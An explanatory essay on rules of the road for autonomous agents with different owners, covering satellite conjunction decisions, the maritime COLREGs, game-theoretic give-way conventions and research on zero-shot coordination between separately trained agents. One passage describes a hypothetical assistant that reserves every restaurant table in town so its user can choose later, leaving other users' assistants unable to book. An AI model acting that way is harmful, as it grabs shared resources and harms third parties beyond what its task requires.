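# Rules of the Road for Autonomous Agents with Different Owners

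## The problem: many owners, shared space and no controller

Rules of the road are shared rules that keep independently steered vehicles from running into one another. Drivers, pilots and ships' officers have long had them. Similar rules are now needed for machines that choose their own actions, such as autonomous ships, self-steering satellites, and AI programs that book, buy and sell. Many of these machines serve different owners while using the same water, orbits or online services, and often no authority directs them all.

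Suppose a tracking service warns two companies that their satellites will pass dangerously close to each other in two days, with an estimated collision probability of 1 in 20,000. The service cannot order either company to move. As D'Amico, Bogdanowitsch and Wang (2025) explain in *Space Safety and Sustainability*, the operators must decide between themselves what to do, often by email. Company A moves its satellites whenever the risk exceeds 3 in 10 million, but Company B uses the customary threshold of 1 in 10,000, which does not require it to act here. If A moves, it alone pays for a manoeuvre that protects both satellites. If A departs from its usual rule and waits, nobody can make B move.

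In its half-yearly report to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) says it uses the lower of the two thresholds and that the higher one is the industry standard. Its Starlink internet satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state answerable for what its companies do in space, but it sets up no international body to enforce this. Authority can be disputed even within one country. CircleID's *Who Should Regulate Space?* reports that Congress has challenged the US communications regulator's power over satellite safety. Robin Dickey, a policy analyst at The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit that advises the government on space, compares satellite operators to two ship captains approaching each other in fog who have no horn or radio, must look up each other's email address before they can talk, and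 can never refuel.

### Agents, principals and encounters

An *agent* is a machine or program that chooses its own actions. A *principal* is the person, company or state that an agent acts for. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the words in much the same way in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, and acknowledge that the line between an agent and an ordinary AI system is not always clear. Satellites are a borderline case because most take their commands from the ground, so it makes sense to count a satellite and the software that steers it as one agent.

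An *encounter* is a situation in which two or more agents would collide or otherwise conflict if none of them changed its plans. The conflict doesn't have to be physical. For example, two shopping programs that both plan to buy the last seat on a flight are in an encounter.

Agents often have to guess whether they are in a conflict. *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026) stresses that a collision probability is an estimate that depends on predicted paths, tracking quality, the assumed size of the objects and the geometry of the approach. Two operators with different tracking data can therefore disagree about whether the same two satellites are in danger of colliding.

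### What changes when the owners differ

If one company owned both satellites, an engineer could compare their fuel and workload and move whichever had more to spare. With two owners that comparison is hard, because B's fuel reserve and plans are private. B may also have a motive to misrepresent them. Dickey points out that if the more manoeuvrable satellite has to yield, operators have a reason to describe their satellites as less manoeuvrable than they are.

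The software also differs. A's threshold is more than 300 times lower than B's, so the same warning can make A's system move while B's does nothing. Oktenli warns that one fleet's manoeuvre can invalidate another operator's forecast, prompt a second manoeuvre and produce new close approaches, though the essay does not call such a cascade inevitable. The worry is that traffic may be unsafe even if each fleet behaves sensibly.

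Operators also cannot always trust the information they get from each other. They can share an *ephemeris*, a file of a satellite's predicted positions over time, which includes planned manoeuvres if the operator enters them. SpaceX has found files that put satellites from stable circular orbits on physically implausible paths, and others whose margins of error were far too small. Much of this is probably accidental (SpaceX blames some of it on unreliable thrusters and badly planned manoeuvres), but other operators are misled about the satellite's position either way. According to Dickey, an operator who gets no reply often cannot tell whether the address was wrong, the timing was bad or the other side refused to answer. After Starlink satellites passed near the Chinese space station in 2021, China and the United States disagreed about whether China had tried to make contact.

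Finally, each operator would rather the other one moved. A manoeuvre burns fuel and so shortens a satellite's life, as Victoria Bela notes in the *South China Morning Post*, and it may interrupt the satellite's work. SpaceX reports that, outside standing agreements, other operators' satellites moved for its own fewer than 20 times in six months. Freeloading may explain some of this, but an operator with a threshold 300 times lower will usually move first, which leaves the other little danger to respond to.

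Making agents more faithful to their owners would not fix any of this. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents can do exactly what their principals want and still conflict if the principals want incompatible things.

### Controller, rule or protocol

One remedy is a controller that watches all the agents and tells each what to do, as air traffic control does with aircraft. A controller needs a view of all the traffic, a working link to every agent and authority over them all. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, an early study of rules for groups of robots, thought it unreasonable to expect one person to control machines that many people program and that come and go. They also expected a central arbiter to be overwhelmed by requests. Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*,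 add that such a system is sensitive to failure of the controller.

In orbit the obstacle is more basic, because states have never given anyone the authority to direct traffic. By Oktenli's account, the US Commerce Department's new traffic service had 70 pilot users with more than 11,345 satellites in August 2026. The service supplies information, but each operator still decides whether to move its satellites, and Oktenli argues that operators should keep that decision.

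A rule that each agent applies on its own needs no controller. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's example, robots travel along marked paths and all keep to the right, which prevents head-on collisions without any need to communicate. This works only if every robot follows the same rule and can perceive whatever the rule depends on.

Shoham and Tennenholtz studied robots moving on a grid of *n* by *n* squares. Robots that cannot sense one another can still avoid every collision by circulating along one fixed loop that passes through every square, but the delay grows with *n*². On a grid of 100 by 100 squares the loop is 10,000 squares long, and a robot whose destination is the square just behind it must travel almost all the way round. Robots that can perceive their neighbours one square away can follow a much better rule, built on one-way lanes and junctions where the first to arrive goes first.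 Provided the grid is not too crowded, they then travel close to their best routes.

A badly drafted rule can prevent crashes but leave cars stuck. Karpas and colleagues consider a law under which a car may enter a junction only if the crossing road is free. This prevents collisions, but two cars that arrive together may wait for each other forever. Giving one road priority fixes the problem. Something similar may have happened to two driverless Waymo taxis in Miami Beach. Miami New Times describes a video of them sitting motionless at a junction in an apparent standoff while traffic builds up, though the footage alone isn't enough to establish why.

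Karpas and colleagues also set two standards for a good rule. Under the weaker one, every agent reaches its goal when the others are all pursuing their own goals. Under the stronger one, an agent reaches its goal even if the others, while following the rule, only try to block it. The stronger standard is harder to meet, but it is safer to design for when the other agents belong to strangers.

The remaining option is a *coordination protocol*, a fixed procedure for exchanging messages by which agents settle who does what. It can handle cases that no rule covers and use facts that only one side knows, such as how much fuel is left. It needs a channel, an agreed meaning for each message, enough time to finish the exchange and some reason to believe the replies. Hammond and colleagues describe a simple solution for agents with the same preferences, in which one agent announces what it will do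 and the rest fit in, since none gains by lying. Agents with rival principals lack that assurance because they might gain by lying.

Talking also takes effort. Shoham and Tennenholtz feared that agents under no prior constraint would have to negotiate at every step. SpaceX avoids this with standing arrangements for satellites that pass through Starlink's orbits. The other operator is responsible for moving while the close approach is still far off, and SpaceX takes over as the approach gets nearer. They don't need to contact each other each time, and SpaceX can still move if the other operator does nothing. Where there is no arrangement and no contact address, SpaceX says it looks for another way to reach the operator of a high-risk satellite and moves its own satellite if that fails.

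Few real systems rely on one method. Airliners have controllers on the ground and also carry collision-avoidance equipment that advises the pilots directly. Ships follow the COLREGs, the international collision regulations of 1972, but also signal to one another. Shoham and Tennenholtz looked for rules between total control and total freedom that would leave each owner as much freedom as possible while keeping negotiations and appeals to a controller rare.

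### How coordination fails

Agents can have the same goal and still choose incompatible actions, which Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination. To produce it, they trained one language model on US driving practice, where cars pull to the right to let an emergency vehicle through, and another on Indian practice, where cars pull to the left. When the two models were put in the same traffic, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

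The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now old, and the researchers chose the clashing conventions themselves, so the result doesn't show how often such clashes occur in practice. It does show that two agents can be dangerous together even when each is competent under its own conventions. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to reduce the problem, except where agents have no time to communicate.

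A standoff has a different cause, which is that each party wants the other to give way. Two satellite operators both see the danger and know that one move would be enough, but each holds course in the hope that the other will spend the fuel. Game theorists call this the game of chicken. Hammond and colleagues classify it as conflict, which they define as agents with different goals reaching an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the rest. Picking a convention is harder here than in the driving test because the parties care which one is chosen. Owners of old satellites, for example, would benefit from a rule that the newer satellite must move.

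An agent cannot follow a right-of-way rule if it does not know another agent is there, and sometimes it never finds out. SpaceX reports that after a launch, the US military can take anywhere from a day to several weeks to catalogue the new satellites and start checking them for close approaches. Satellites already in the catalogue can also drop out of view. According to SpaceX figures in WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026), Starlink met about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, and only about half of their operators shared flight paths. Over six months, SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of a manoeuvre that the other operator had not announced. These were close approaches, not near-collisions, and the count comes only from SpaceX, which has an interest in the issue.

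### Ships, aircraft, satellites and software

Ships usually have minutes to react. D'Amico and colleagues put ships' closing speeds at 30 to 200 kilometres an hour. Crews can detect other ships by eye, by radar and through transponders that broadcast a ship's identity and position. Changing course uses time and fuel that the ship can make up later.

Aircraft can approach each other at up to 1,800 kilometres an hour, which leaves their pilots only seconds to avoid a collision. Aircraft cannot stop and wait, but they can climb or descend briefly with little disruption, and many broadcast their positions.

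Satellites can approach each other at 56,000 kilometres an hour, but their operators respond over hours. Commands have to come from the ground, and operators can often forecast a close approach days ahead. The scarce resource is fuel, because hardly any satellite can be refuelled. Satellites seldom observe one another directly, so operators depend mostly on ground-based radars and telescopes. Precise tracking can locate a satellite to within 10 metres, but the position of a piece of debris may be uncertain by 1 to 10 kilometres.

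Software agents have no position in space, and they encounter each other over things such as a seat, a file or a budget. They can act faster than their principals can follow. An agent that gives way may lose nothing or may lose the whole deal, and each agent sees only what other agents' messages and the services it uses reveal. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. The user loses nothing, but everyone else's assistant finds the town fully booked and cannot tell that most of those tables will come free.

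## How a shared rule prevents collisions

A small game with made-up numbers shows how much a rule would help two satellite operators who are each waiting for the other to move. Two identical agents are on course to collide, and each must hold course or give way without knowing what the other will do. An agent that gives way loses 1, in fuel or delay. If both hold, they collide and each loses 100. If only one gives way, the other loses nothing.

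Identical agents can't all settle on the same fixed choice. If every agent held, any one could give way and lose 1 instead of 100, and if every agent gave way, any one could hold and lose nothing. So each agent has to be a little unpredictable. Suppose the other agent holds with probability *p*. An agent that holds then loses 100*p* on average, while one that gives way always loses 1. If 100*p* were less than 1, agents would do better by holding and would hold more often. If it were more than 1, they would hold less often. The average losses are equal at *p* = 0.01.

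That makes it an *equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing only its own. It is the only equilibrium of this game in which both agents follow the same strategy. Both agents hold in 0.01 × 0.01 of encounters, so 1 encounter in 10,000 is a collision. Both make a detour in 9,801, and exactly one does in only 198. Each agent loses 1 on average, the same as if it always gave way.

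Most of the waste comes from unnecessary second detours, and little comes from collisions. If collisions were ten times as harmful, they would happen in only one in a million encounters, but the agents would still lose a combined 2 per encounter.

The game also makes caution look better than it is, because two agents that both give way in it still get past each other, whereas in a narrow passage they may get stuck. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes two Waymo cars stuck in this way. Both were following a habit of yielding that works well with human drivers, who go ahead when another car yields.

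### Giving each agent a different part

Under a rule based on position, an agent that has the other on its right must give way by changing its plan. When two paths cross, exactly one agent, the *give-way agent*, has the other on its right. The other, the *stand-on agent*, must keep its course and speed so that the give-way agent can predict its movement.

| Per 10,000 encounters | No rule | Position rule |
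|---|---|---|
| Both hold and collide | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly one gives way | 198 | 10,000 |
| Both give way | 9,801 | 0 |
| Average total cost per encounter | 2 | 1 |

No authority has to enforce this rule, because a give-way agent that held course would lose 100 instead of 1, and a stand-on agent that gave way would lose 1 unnecessarily. The opposite rule, giving way to an agent on the left, would work equally well.

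### Choosing a side to pass on

The position rule doesn't cover two agents meeting head-on, since neither is on the other's right. Each can steer to its own right or its own left, and they pass safely only if both make the same choice. Either choice works equally well, so without a rule each agent may as well pick at random, and half of all such encounters end in a collision.

"Keep right" and "keep left" each prevent head-on collisions completely if everyone follows the same rule, and neither favours anybody. A partly shared rule is much less useful. If 90% of agents keep right and 10% keep left, 18% of random head-on encounters still end in a collision. *ConventionPlay* (2026), a study of how to train agents to work with unfamiliar partners, points out that driving on the right also lets vehicles avoid each other without knowing where anyone is going.

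A passing rule can give both agents the same instruction, but a give-way rule has to give different instructions to otherwise identical agents, so it needs some feature that tells them apart. It also puts one agent at a disadvantage in each encounter, which is why give-way rules are harder to agree on.

### Conventions, signals and arbitrary cues

"Keep right" is a *convention*, a pattern of behaviour that each agent prefers to follow as long as the others follow it. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic account in his 1969 book *Convention*. Wikisum's *Lewis*, a set of reading notes on the book, lists his conditions: everyone follows the pattern, expects everyone else to follow it, and prefers to follow it if the others do. Everyone must also know that these conditions hold. A driver who keeps right by habit, with no idea what oncoming drivers will do, is not yet relying on a convention.

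Lewis also required that no agent would have been better off if any one agent, itself or another, had acted differently. The give-way rule meets this condition in the game above. If the stand-on agent had given way too, the give-way agent would still have lost 1. But the agents disagree about which convention to adopt, since each prefers the one that makes the other give way.

An equilibrium alone does not explain why agents would expect one another to play it. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, describes a circular problem in which each player will do its part only if it believes the other will. This problem is most troubling when there are several equilibria, as there are here.

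An outside signal can settle the choice. In what Aumann calls a *correlated equilibrium*, each player receives a suggested action that depends on a chance event, and no player gains by ignoring its suggestion if the others follow theirs. Traffic lights work roughly like this. In the collision game, the two agents could watch one coin toss, with A giving way on heads and B on tails. They would never collide, and each would lose 0.5 on average. The position rule makes the same kind of assignment without a coin, because which agent gives way depends on the geometry of the encounter, and both can see the result.

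A signal can work even better if each player sees only part of it. In Aumann's example, two players who both yield gain 6 each. If only one yields, it gains 2 and the other gains 7, and if neither yields, both gain nothing. Without a signal, the players' gains at equilibrium are 2 and 7, 7 and 2, or about 4.67 each. If a chance device picks one of three outcomes with equal probability (both yield, only the first yields, only the second yields) and tells each player only its own part, both gain 5 on average. A player told to yield doesn't know whether the other was also told to yield, and it expects to gain 4 by obeying and 3.5 by refusing.

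Skyrms (2023) notes that some conventions built on such signals leave everyone better off than any convention in Lewis's sense, and that people learn them in laboratory experiments. For collision avoidance, a public signal is usually enough, because once one agent detours, a second detour seldom helps anyone.

The distinguishing feature can be arbitrary. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) studied animals that fight over a prize worth *V* and risk an injury that reduces their payoff by *D*. When the rivals are identical and *D* is greater than *V*, the stable strategy is to escalate with probability *V*/*D*. With a prize of 1 and an injury of 100, that probability is 0.01, the same as in the collision game.

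The model then adds a label, such as which animal found the prize first, and assumes that it affects neither the animals' strength nor the value of winning. This creates two new stable rules. In one, the finder fights and the latecomer retreats, and in the other, the latecomer fights and the finder retreats. A rule is stable if, once the whole population follows it, a rare individual that behaves differently does no better. When all the animals follow the same rule, they win about half their contests and never get hurt.

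Real labels usually matter a little, and Maynard Smith and Parker admit that they can give no example of one that has no effect. They also found that a perverse rule, under which the animal with more to lose retreats, can be stable, so a rule's survival is poor evidence that it is good.

### Laws that a designer sets in advance

Engineers can write rules for agents before the agents first meet, whereas animals' rules have to evolve. Shoham and Tennenholtz define a *social law* as a set of prohibitions, each of which bars every agent from taking a certain action in certain circumstances. A law is useful if every agent can still make a plan that is certain to reach its goals, whatever the others do within the law. A ban on all movement would prevent every collision, but it would not be useful because agents that need to move could not reach their goals.

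Each new prohibition makes the other agents more predictable, but it also rules out something an agent might have wanted to do. Shoham and Tennenholtz calculated the resulting delay for their robots on a grid of *n* by *n* squares. Under their better law, a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes about *t* + 2*n* steps, so a trip of *n* squares may take three times as long. Long trips use hardly any extra energy, because a waiting robot can switch itself off.

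Obvious rules can fail. Shoham and Tennenholtz report that giving way to a robot on the right soon produces deadlocks. If four robots reach a crossroads from four directions, for example, each waits for the one on its right and none moves. They also proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But a designer has to solve the problem only once, and can often exploit the structure of a particular setting.

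Several laws may pass the test. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposes choosing one that restricts agents as little as possible, so that they can adapt to changes in their abilities or goals without getting in each other's way.

All this assumes that agents obey the law. Tennenholtz (1998) recognised that this assumption is reasonable when one designer supplies both the law and the agents, but that some laws would be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer. A law for such agents therefore also has to be an equilibrium.

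### Agents that learn different conventions

Agents can acquire conventions that nobody wrote down. Developers often train cooperative agents by *self-play*, in which a program practises with copies of itself. Suppose two copies practise passing each other head-on. Some accident early in training makes them favour the left, and with practice they stop colliding. Another developer's pair may settle on the right by the same process. An agent from one pair will then collide with an agent from the other when they meet head-on, although neither collides with its own copy.

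*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes such agents as acquiring conventions in Lewis's sense. According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), even agents trained with the same algorithm can fail to coordinate when their training differed only in the random seed.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed the best-known remedy in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, with cases such as driverless cars from rival firms in mind. They start with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the 1-point levers, but a stranger has probably settled on a different one, so they average only about 0.11 points. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the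 only one that both players can single out.

*Other-play* trains agents to find that choice. In each practice game, the computer shuffles the interchangeable labels separately for each agent. "Pull the third lever" then fails because the partner's third lever is a different one, while "pull the odd one out" still works. The agents therefore learn a strategy that does not depend on arbitrary labels.

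Hu and colleagues then tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on limited hints. The maximum score is 25. Agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 with their usual partners and 2.52 with separately trained ones. In one pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second". Other-play raised the score with separately trained partners to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also practised predicting which cards were playable.

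In traffic, however, left and right are mirror images, so other-play removes "keep right" along with every other arbitrary convention. Without an equivalent of the 0.9 lever, the agents have to guess. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports a related problem: other-play can produce several equally good strategies that are incompatible with one another, and it has no consistent way to choose between them.

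Other-play requires developers to know in advance which labels are interchangeable. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, avoid this by rewarding agents during training for keeping their choices random. They proved that with a large enough reward for randomness, an idealised version of the training always ends at the same strategy, wherever it starts. In Hanabi, the approach beat all earlier specialised methods at play between separately trained agents. In another game, Yokai, every run reached the same strategy, but that strategy was extremely poor.

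Compatibility is therefore not enough. Agents that treat left and right alike still need something to break the tie.

In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) let agents break ties by observing where their partners direct their attention. In the simplest test, two agents must choose the same card out of five. They have seven steps to point at cards and watch each other, and then each chooses privately. In this game and two harder ones, agents trained this way did better with unfamiliar partners than other-play agents did. The method works only if agents can observe each other's attention, so it is closer to a communication channel than to a rule.

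Hayler and colleagues found that leading language models, too, often choose incompatible conventions, and that a short written rule shared in advance helps in some games. For a choice like left or right, the simplest solution is still for developers to agree on a side before they train anything.

### What a usable rule needs

Both agents must be able to observe whatever the rule depends on. "The agent with more fuel gives way" is useless if fuel levels are private. A rule can also make mistakes more dangerous, because agents rely on it. Suppose each agent in the collision game misreads its position once in 100 encounters and nobody corrects the mistake in time. In 99 out of 10,000 encounters, the give-way agent holds by mistake while the stand-on agent correctly holds, and they collide. Without any rule, there was 1 collision in 10,000 encounters. With this game's payoffs, agents should stop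 relying on the rule once each misreads its position more than about once in 200 encounters.

Maynard Smith and Parker found the same weakness in animal contests, where escalated fights return when rivals misjudge the cue. They also examined bluffing. If size settles contests and a mane makes an animal look bigger more easily than growing does, manes will spread until rivals can tell a mane from real size. Satellite operators that understate how well they can manoeuvre would also be bluffing. Position is a good basis for a rule partly because it is hard to fake at close range.

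The rule must also give both agents the same single answer. Shoham and Tennenholtz's first-come rule for junctions therefore has a tie-break, which favours robots moving along columns. A rule based on position needs a similar supplement for head-on meetings and a clear boundary between these and crossings. Otherwise one agent may treat an encounter as a crossing while the other treats it as head-on.

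Finally, each agent must be better off following the rule when the others follow it. A signal cannot create that incentive on its own. Aumann considers a coin toss that assigns roles in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. Both players have reason to ignore the assigned roles, even though the toss is fair. Collision avoidance is easier because a crash hurts both sides, but the incentive disappears if giving way is worse for an agent than colliding. Agents that meet repeatedly can also punish cheating, which makes more rules workable.

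### When the same side always gives way

A position rule usually spreads the burden, because an agent that has the other on its right today may have it on its left tomorrow. If each position comes up equally often, each agent's burden averages 0.5 per encounter, compared with 1 without a rule.

Suppose instead that the smaller company's agent must always give way. There are still no collisions and the total cost is still 1, but the smaller company bears all of it. That is the same as its average cost with no rule, so the entire saving goes to the larger company. The smaller company's agent should still give way in any encounter, because giving way costs 1 and a collision costs 100. But the company has no reason to support the rule, and good reason to lobby against it or to make its agents look like the favoured kind.

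Agents that always lose under a rule may stop obeying it. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, makes this argument about animals that need a long-term territory to breed. If territories are scarce and everyone respects ownership, an animal without one will probably never breed, so it has almost nothing to lose by fighting an owner, even though the fight may kill it. Grafen calls a feature *divisive* if respecting it condemns some individuals to lose every contest from some point in their lives onwards. Deferring to youth would be divisive because the old would lose all their remaining contests, whereas deferring to age lets the young win once they grow old.

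Grafen's argument applies when yielding is nearly as bad as fighting. It doesn't apply to a ship that loses five minutes to a detour, because a collision would be far worse. It might apply to a software agent that must give up every contested purchase, since a clash that ruins the deal for both sides would leave that agent no worse off than yielding.

Taking turns is fairer, but it can be wasteful when giving way costs one agent more than the other. If giving way costs A 1 and B 10, a rule that A always gives way costs 1 per encounter, while alternating costs 5.5 on average. B could pay A 2 each time A gives way, and both would be better off than if they took turns. They would need a way to make payments and some reason to believe each other's stated costs.

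## How the collision regulations at sea assign duties, and where their wording is vague

Sailing ships in the same waters mostly moved with the same wind and tide, and for centuries they managed without general collision rules, but steamships could head in any direction. *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* (Porathe, 2019) traces the first rules for steamships to 1840, when Trinity House, a maritime corporation in London, told those meeting in a narrow channel to pass with the other ship on their left (port) side. Steamships on crossing courses had to turn right (to starboard). An Act of Parliament combined the two instructions in 1846. *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations* (Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel, 2022) reports that by 1864 Britain and France had a standard set of rules that more than 30 countries adopted.

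The COLREGs of 1972 developed from these rules and have been in force since 1977. *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, from the US ocean agency NOAA, sets out the international text beside the American variations. The steering rules roughly follow the order of events in an encounter, so one example can illustrate most of them.

Ship A is heading north and ship B is heading west, both under engine power at 15 knots (28 kilometres an hour). Each is 3 nautical miles from the point where their courses cross, so both will arrive there in 12 minutes. They are now 4.24 nautical miles apart. B is 45 degrees off A's starboard bow, and A is 45 degrees off B's port bow.

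### Detecting the other ship and judging the risk

Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out by sight, by hearing and by every other means that suits the conditions. A ship without a crew on board has to rely on sensors for this. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews the options, none of which works in all conditions. Haze, rain, snow and darkness degrade ordinary cameras. Infrared cameras work at night but lose range in heavy rain. Long-wavelength radar works in bad weather but is poor at resolving small boats, while shorter-wavelength radar finds small boats better but is affected more by rain. Weather hardly affects the transponder signals that ships broadcast, but a crew can switch the transponder off or transmit false data.

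Rule 6 requires a safe speed, at which the ship can avoid a collision and stop within a distance that suits the conditions. It gives no figure, only factors to consider, including visibility, traffic, the ship's stopping distance, wind and current, and the depth of the water. Ships with radar must also allow for its limitations.

Under Rule 7, a crew must use all available means to decide whether there is a risk of collision. The classic test is to take repeated compass bearings of the other ship. If the bearing barely changes as the ships get closer, they are on course to collide. A's crew would find that B's bearing stays the same.

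A computer can do the same test with two numbers, the time until the ships are closest and the distance between them at that moment. If **r** and **v** are B's position and velocity relative to A, the time is −(**r** · **v**)/|**v**|², and the distance is the length of **r** + **v***t* at that time. Here B is 3 miles east and 3 miles north of A, and relative to A it moves west at 15 knots and south at 15 knots. The time is 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, and the distance is zero.

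Both tests assume that neither ship turns. The bearing test can also fail close to a very large ship or a long tow, because the bearing of one end may change while the other end remains on a collision course. *COLREG* (2026), the current edition of the rules, keeps the warning against assumptions based on scanty radar information and the requirement that the crew assume a risk exists if there is any doubt.

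Rule 8 requires any action to avoid a collision to be positive, taken in ample time and consistent with good seamanship. A change of course or speed should be large enough for the other ship to notice by eye or on radar, and crews should avoid a series of small changes. The ships must pass at a safe distance, and a turn must not create a close encounter with a third ship. A ship may also slow down or stop.

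### Overtaking, head-on and crossing

Rules 13 to 15 sort encounters by geometry. A ship is overtaking if it comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other ship's beam, the line straight out from its side. The overtaking ship must keep clear until it is completely past, and drawing level does not make it a crossing ship. A crew that is unsure whether it is overtaking must assume that it is.

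When two ships under power meet head-on, both must turn to starboard and pass port side to port side. The rule applies when their courses are opposite or nearly opposite, with the other ship "ahead or nearly ahead". Here too, a crew in doubt must assume that it does.

When two ships under power cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid passing ahead. In the example, A has to give way and would normally turn to starboard and pass behind B.

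The ships' lights follow the same geometry. Each ship shows a green light to starboard and a red light to port, each covering 112.5 degrees from straight ahead, and a white light covers the remaining 135 degrees astern. At night the crew of an overtaking ship sees only the white light. In the example, A's crew sees B's red light and has to give way, while B's crew sees A's green light. Both crews can therefore see what determines their roles. But the regulations give an exact angle only for the boundary between overtaking and crossing, and leave the boundary between crossing and head-on to judgement.

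### What the give-way and stand-on ships must do

Rule 16 requires the give-way ship to take "early and substantial action to keep well clear". The later the ship turns, the larger the turn must be. If two ships with the same speed are on a collision course and one turns by an angle θ, the closest distance between them will be *R* × sin(θ/2), where *R* is their distance apart when it turns. The table applies this formula to A, assuming that A can change course instantly. A real ship takes time to turn, so it would need to start sooner.

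| Minutes left | Distance apart (nautical miles) | Closest distance after a 30-degree turn | Turn needed to pass 1 nautical mile apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.24 | 1.10 | 27 degrees |
| 9 | 3.18 | 0.82 | 37 degrees |
| 6 | 2.12 | 0.55 | 56 degrees |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.27 | 141 degrees |

Rule 17 covers B, the "stand-on" ship. In its guide to the new regulations, the U.S. Coast Guard (1973) explained "stand-on" with the older word "privileged". That word is misleading, because B has duties too, and they change as the ships approach each other.

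While the ships are too far apart for any risk of collision, Rule 17 does not apply and B can manoeuvre as it likes. Once there is a risk, B must keep its course and speed. If it becomes apparent that A is not taking appropriate action, B may manoeuvre on its own to avoid the collision, though it does not yet have to. When the ships are so close that A can no longer prevent a collision alone, B must do whatever will best help to avoid it. A's duty to keep clear lasts throughout.

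None of these stages has a set time or distance. It is especially hard to tell when the last one begins, since that depends on how sharply A can turn, which B's crew may not know. In the stage before, B loses room to escape if it waits, but if it moves early, it may do so just as A begins a late but adequate turn.

Under Rule 17, a stand-on ship such as B that acts early in a crossing should therefore avoid turning to port for a ship on its own port side, if circumstances allow. If only A turns, 30 degrees to starboard with six minutes left, the ships pass 0.55 nautical miles apart. If B turns 30 degrees to port at the same moment as A, the turns cancel out and the ships collide. If B turns 30 degrees to starboard instead, they pass 1.06 nautical miles apart.

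### Vessel types, fog and emergencies

Rule 18 ranks vessels by type, and this ranking overrides the crossing and head-on rules. A ship under power gives way to sailing vessels, vessels engaged in fishing, vessels whose work restricts their movement (such as cable layers), and vessels that have lost the ability to manoeuvre. Sailing vessels give way to the other three groups and follow a separate rule, based on the wind, when they meet each other. Fishing vessels give way, as far as they can, to the last two groups. The ranking does not apply to overtaking, so a yacht that overtakes a tanker must keep clear of it.

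The ranking mostly requires the vessel that can manoeuvre more easily to give way. A shipowner, like a satellite operator, might be tempted to understate that ability. But most of these categories depend on something visible, such as nets in the water or sails without an engine running, and vessels must display lights or shapes that indicate their status.

Rules 11 to 18 apply only to vessels in sight of one another. When fog or heavy rain hides them from each other, Rule 19 applies instead, and there is no stand-on ship. A ship that detects another by radar alone must determine whether a close approach is developing and, if so, act in ample time. It should avoid turning to port for a ship ahead of its beam, unless it is overtaking that ship. A crew that hears a fog signal apparently from ahead must slow to the minimum speed at which the ship can still be steered, unless it has established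 that there is no risk of collision.

In fog, Rule 19 works like a passing rule for A and B. Both would have to act, and neither should turn to port. If each turned 30 degrees to starboard with 12 minutes left, they would pass 2.1 nautical miles apart.

Deciding when to switch is difficult. The rules define ships as in sight only when one "can be observed visually from the other", but do not specify whether a thermal image counts. Porathe points out that fog often lies in banks, so a ship in clear air may still have to apply Rule 19 because the other ship is hidden. Porathe suggests that an autonomous ship could look for ships that appear on its radar but not on its camera. Without such a check, B might pick up A on an infrared camera and hold its course as the stand-on ship, while A's crew sees only fog and expects B to turn as well.

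Rule 2 allows a ship to depart from any of the other rules when special circumstances make this necessary to avoid immediate danger. But it also holds the owner, master and crew answerable for neglecting the rules or any precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" may require. As Porathe summarizes it, a crew must always follow the rules and must also break them when that is the only way to prevent an accident. After a collision, there is a good chance that someone has violated one of these two requirements.

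### Words that leave room for judgement

Hannaford and colleagues asked 223 licensed deck officers to compare the wording of some rules with possible amendments for autonomous ships. Several amendments replaced a vague phrase with a number. The table lists the main vague phrases, with numbers from that survey and other sources.

| Phrase | Rule | A number offered for it |
|---|---|---|
| "ordinary practice of seamen" | 2 | None |
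| "safe speed" | 6, 19 | None; the survey offered preset limits for each location |
| "if there is any doubt" | 7 | None |
| "ample time" | 8, 19 | None |
| "good seamanship" | 8 | None; the survey added "not making a nautical error" |
| "readily apparent" | 8 | A turn of at least 15 degrees |
| "safe distance" | 8 | At least 0.5 nautical miles |
| "nearly ahead" | 14 | Within 5 or 10 degrees of the bow, in many programs |
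| "early and substantial" | 16 | Acting at 2 nautical miles in open water, 1 in restricted water |
| "as soon as it becomes apparent" | 17 | 6 minutes before a predicted pass within 0.5 nautical miles |

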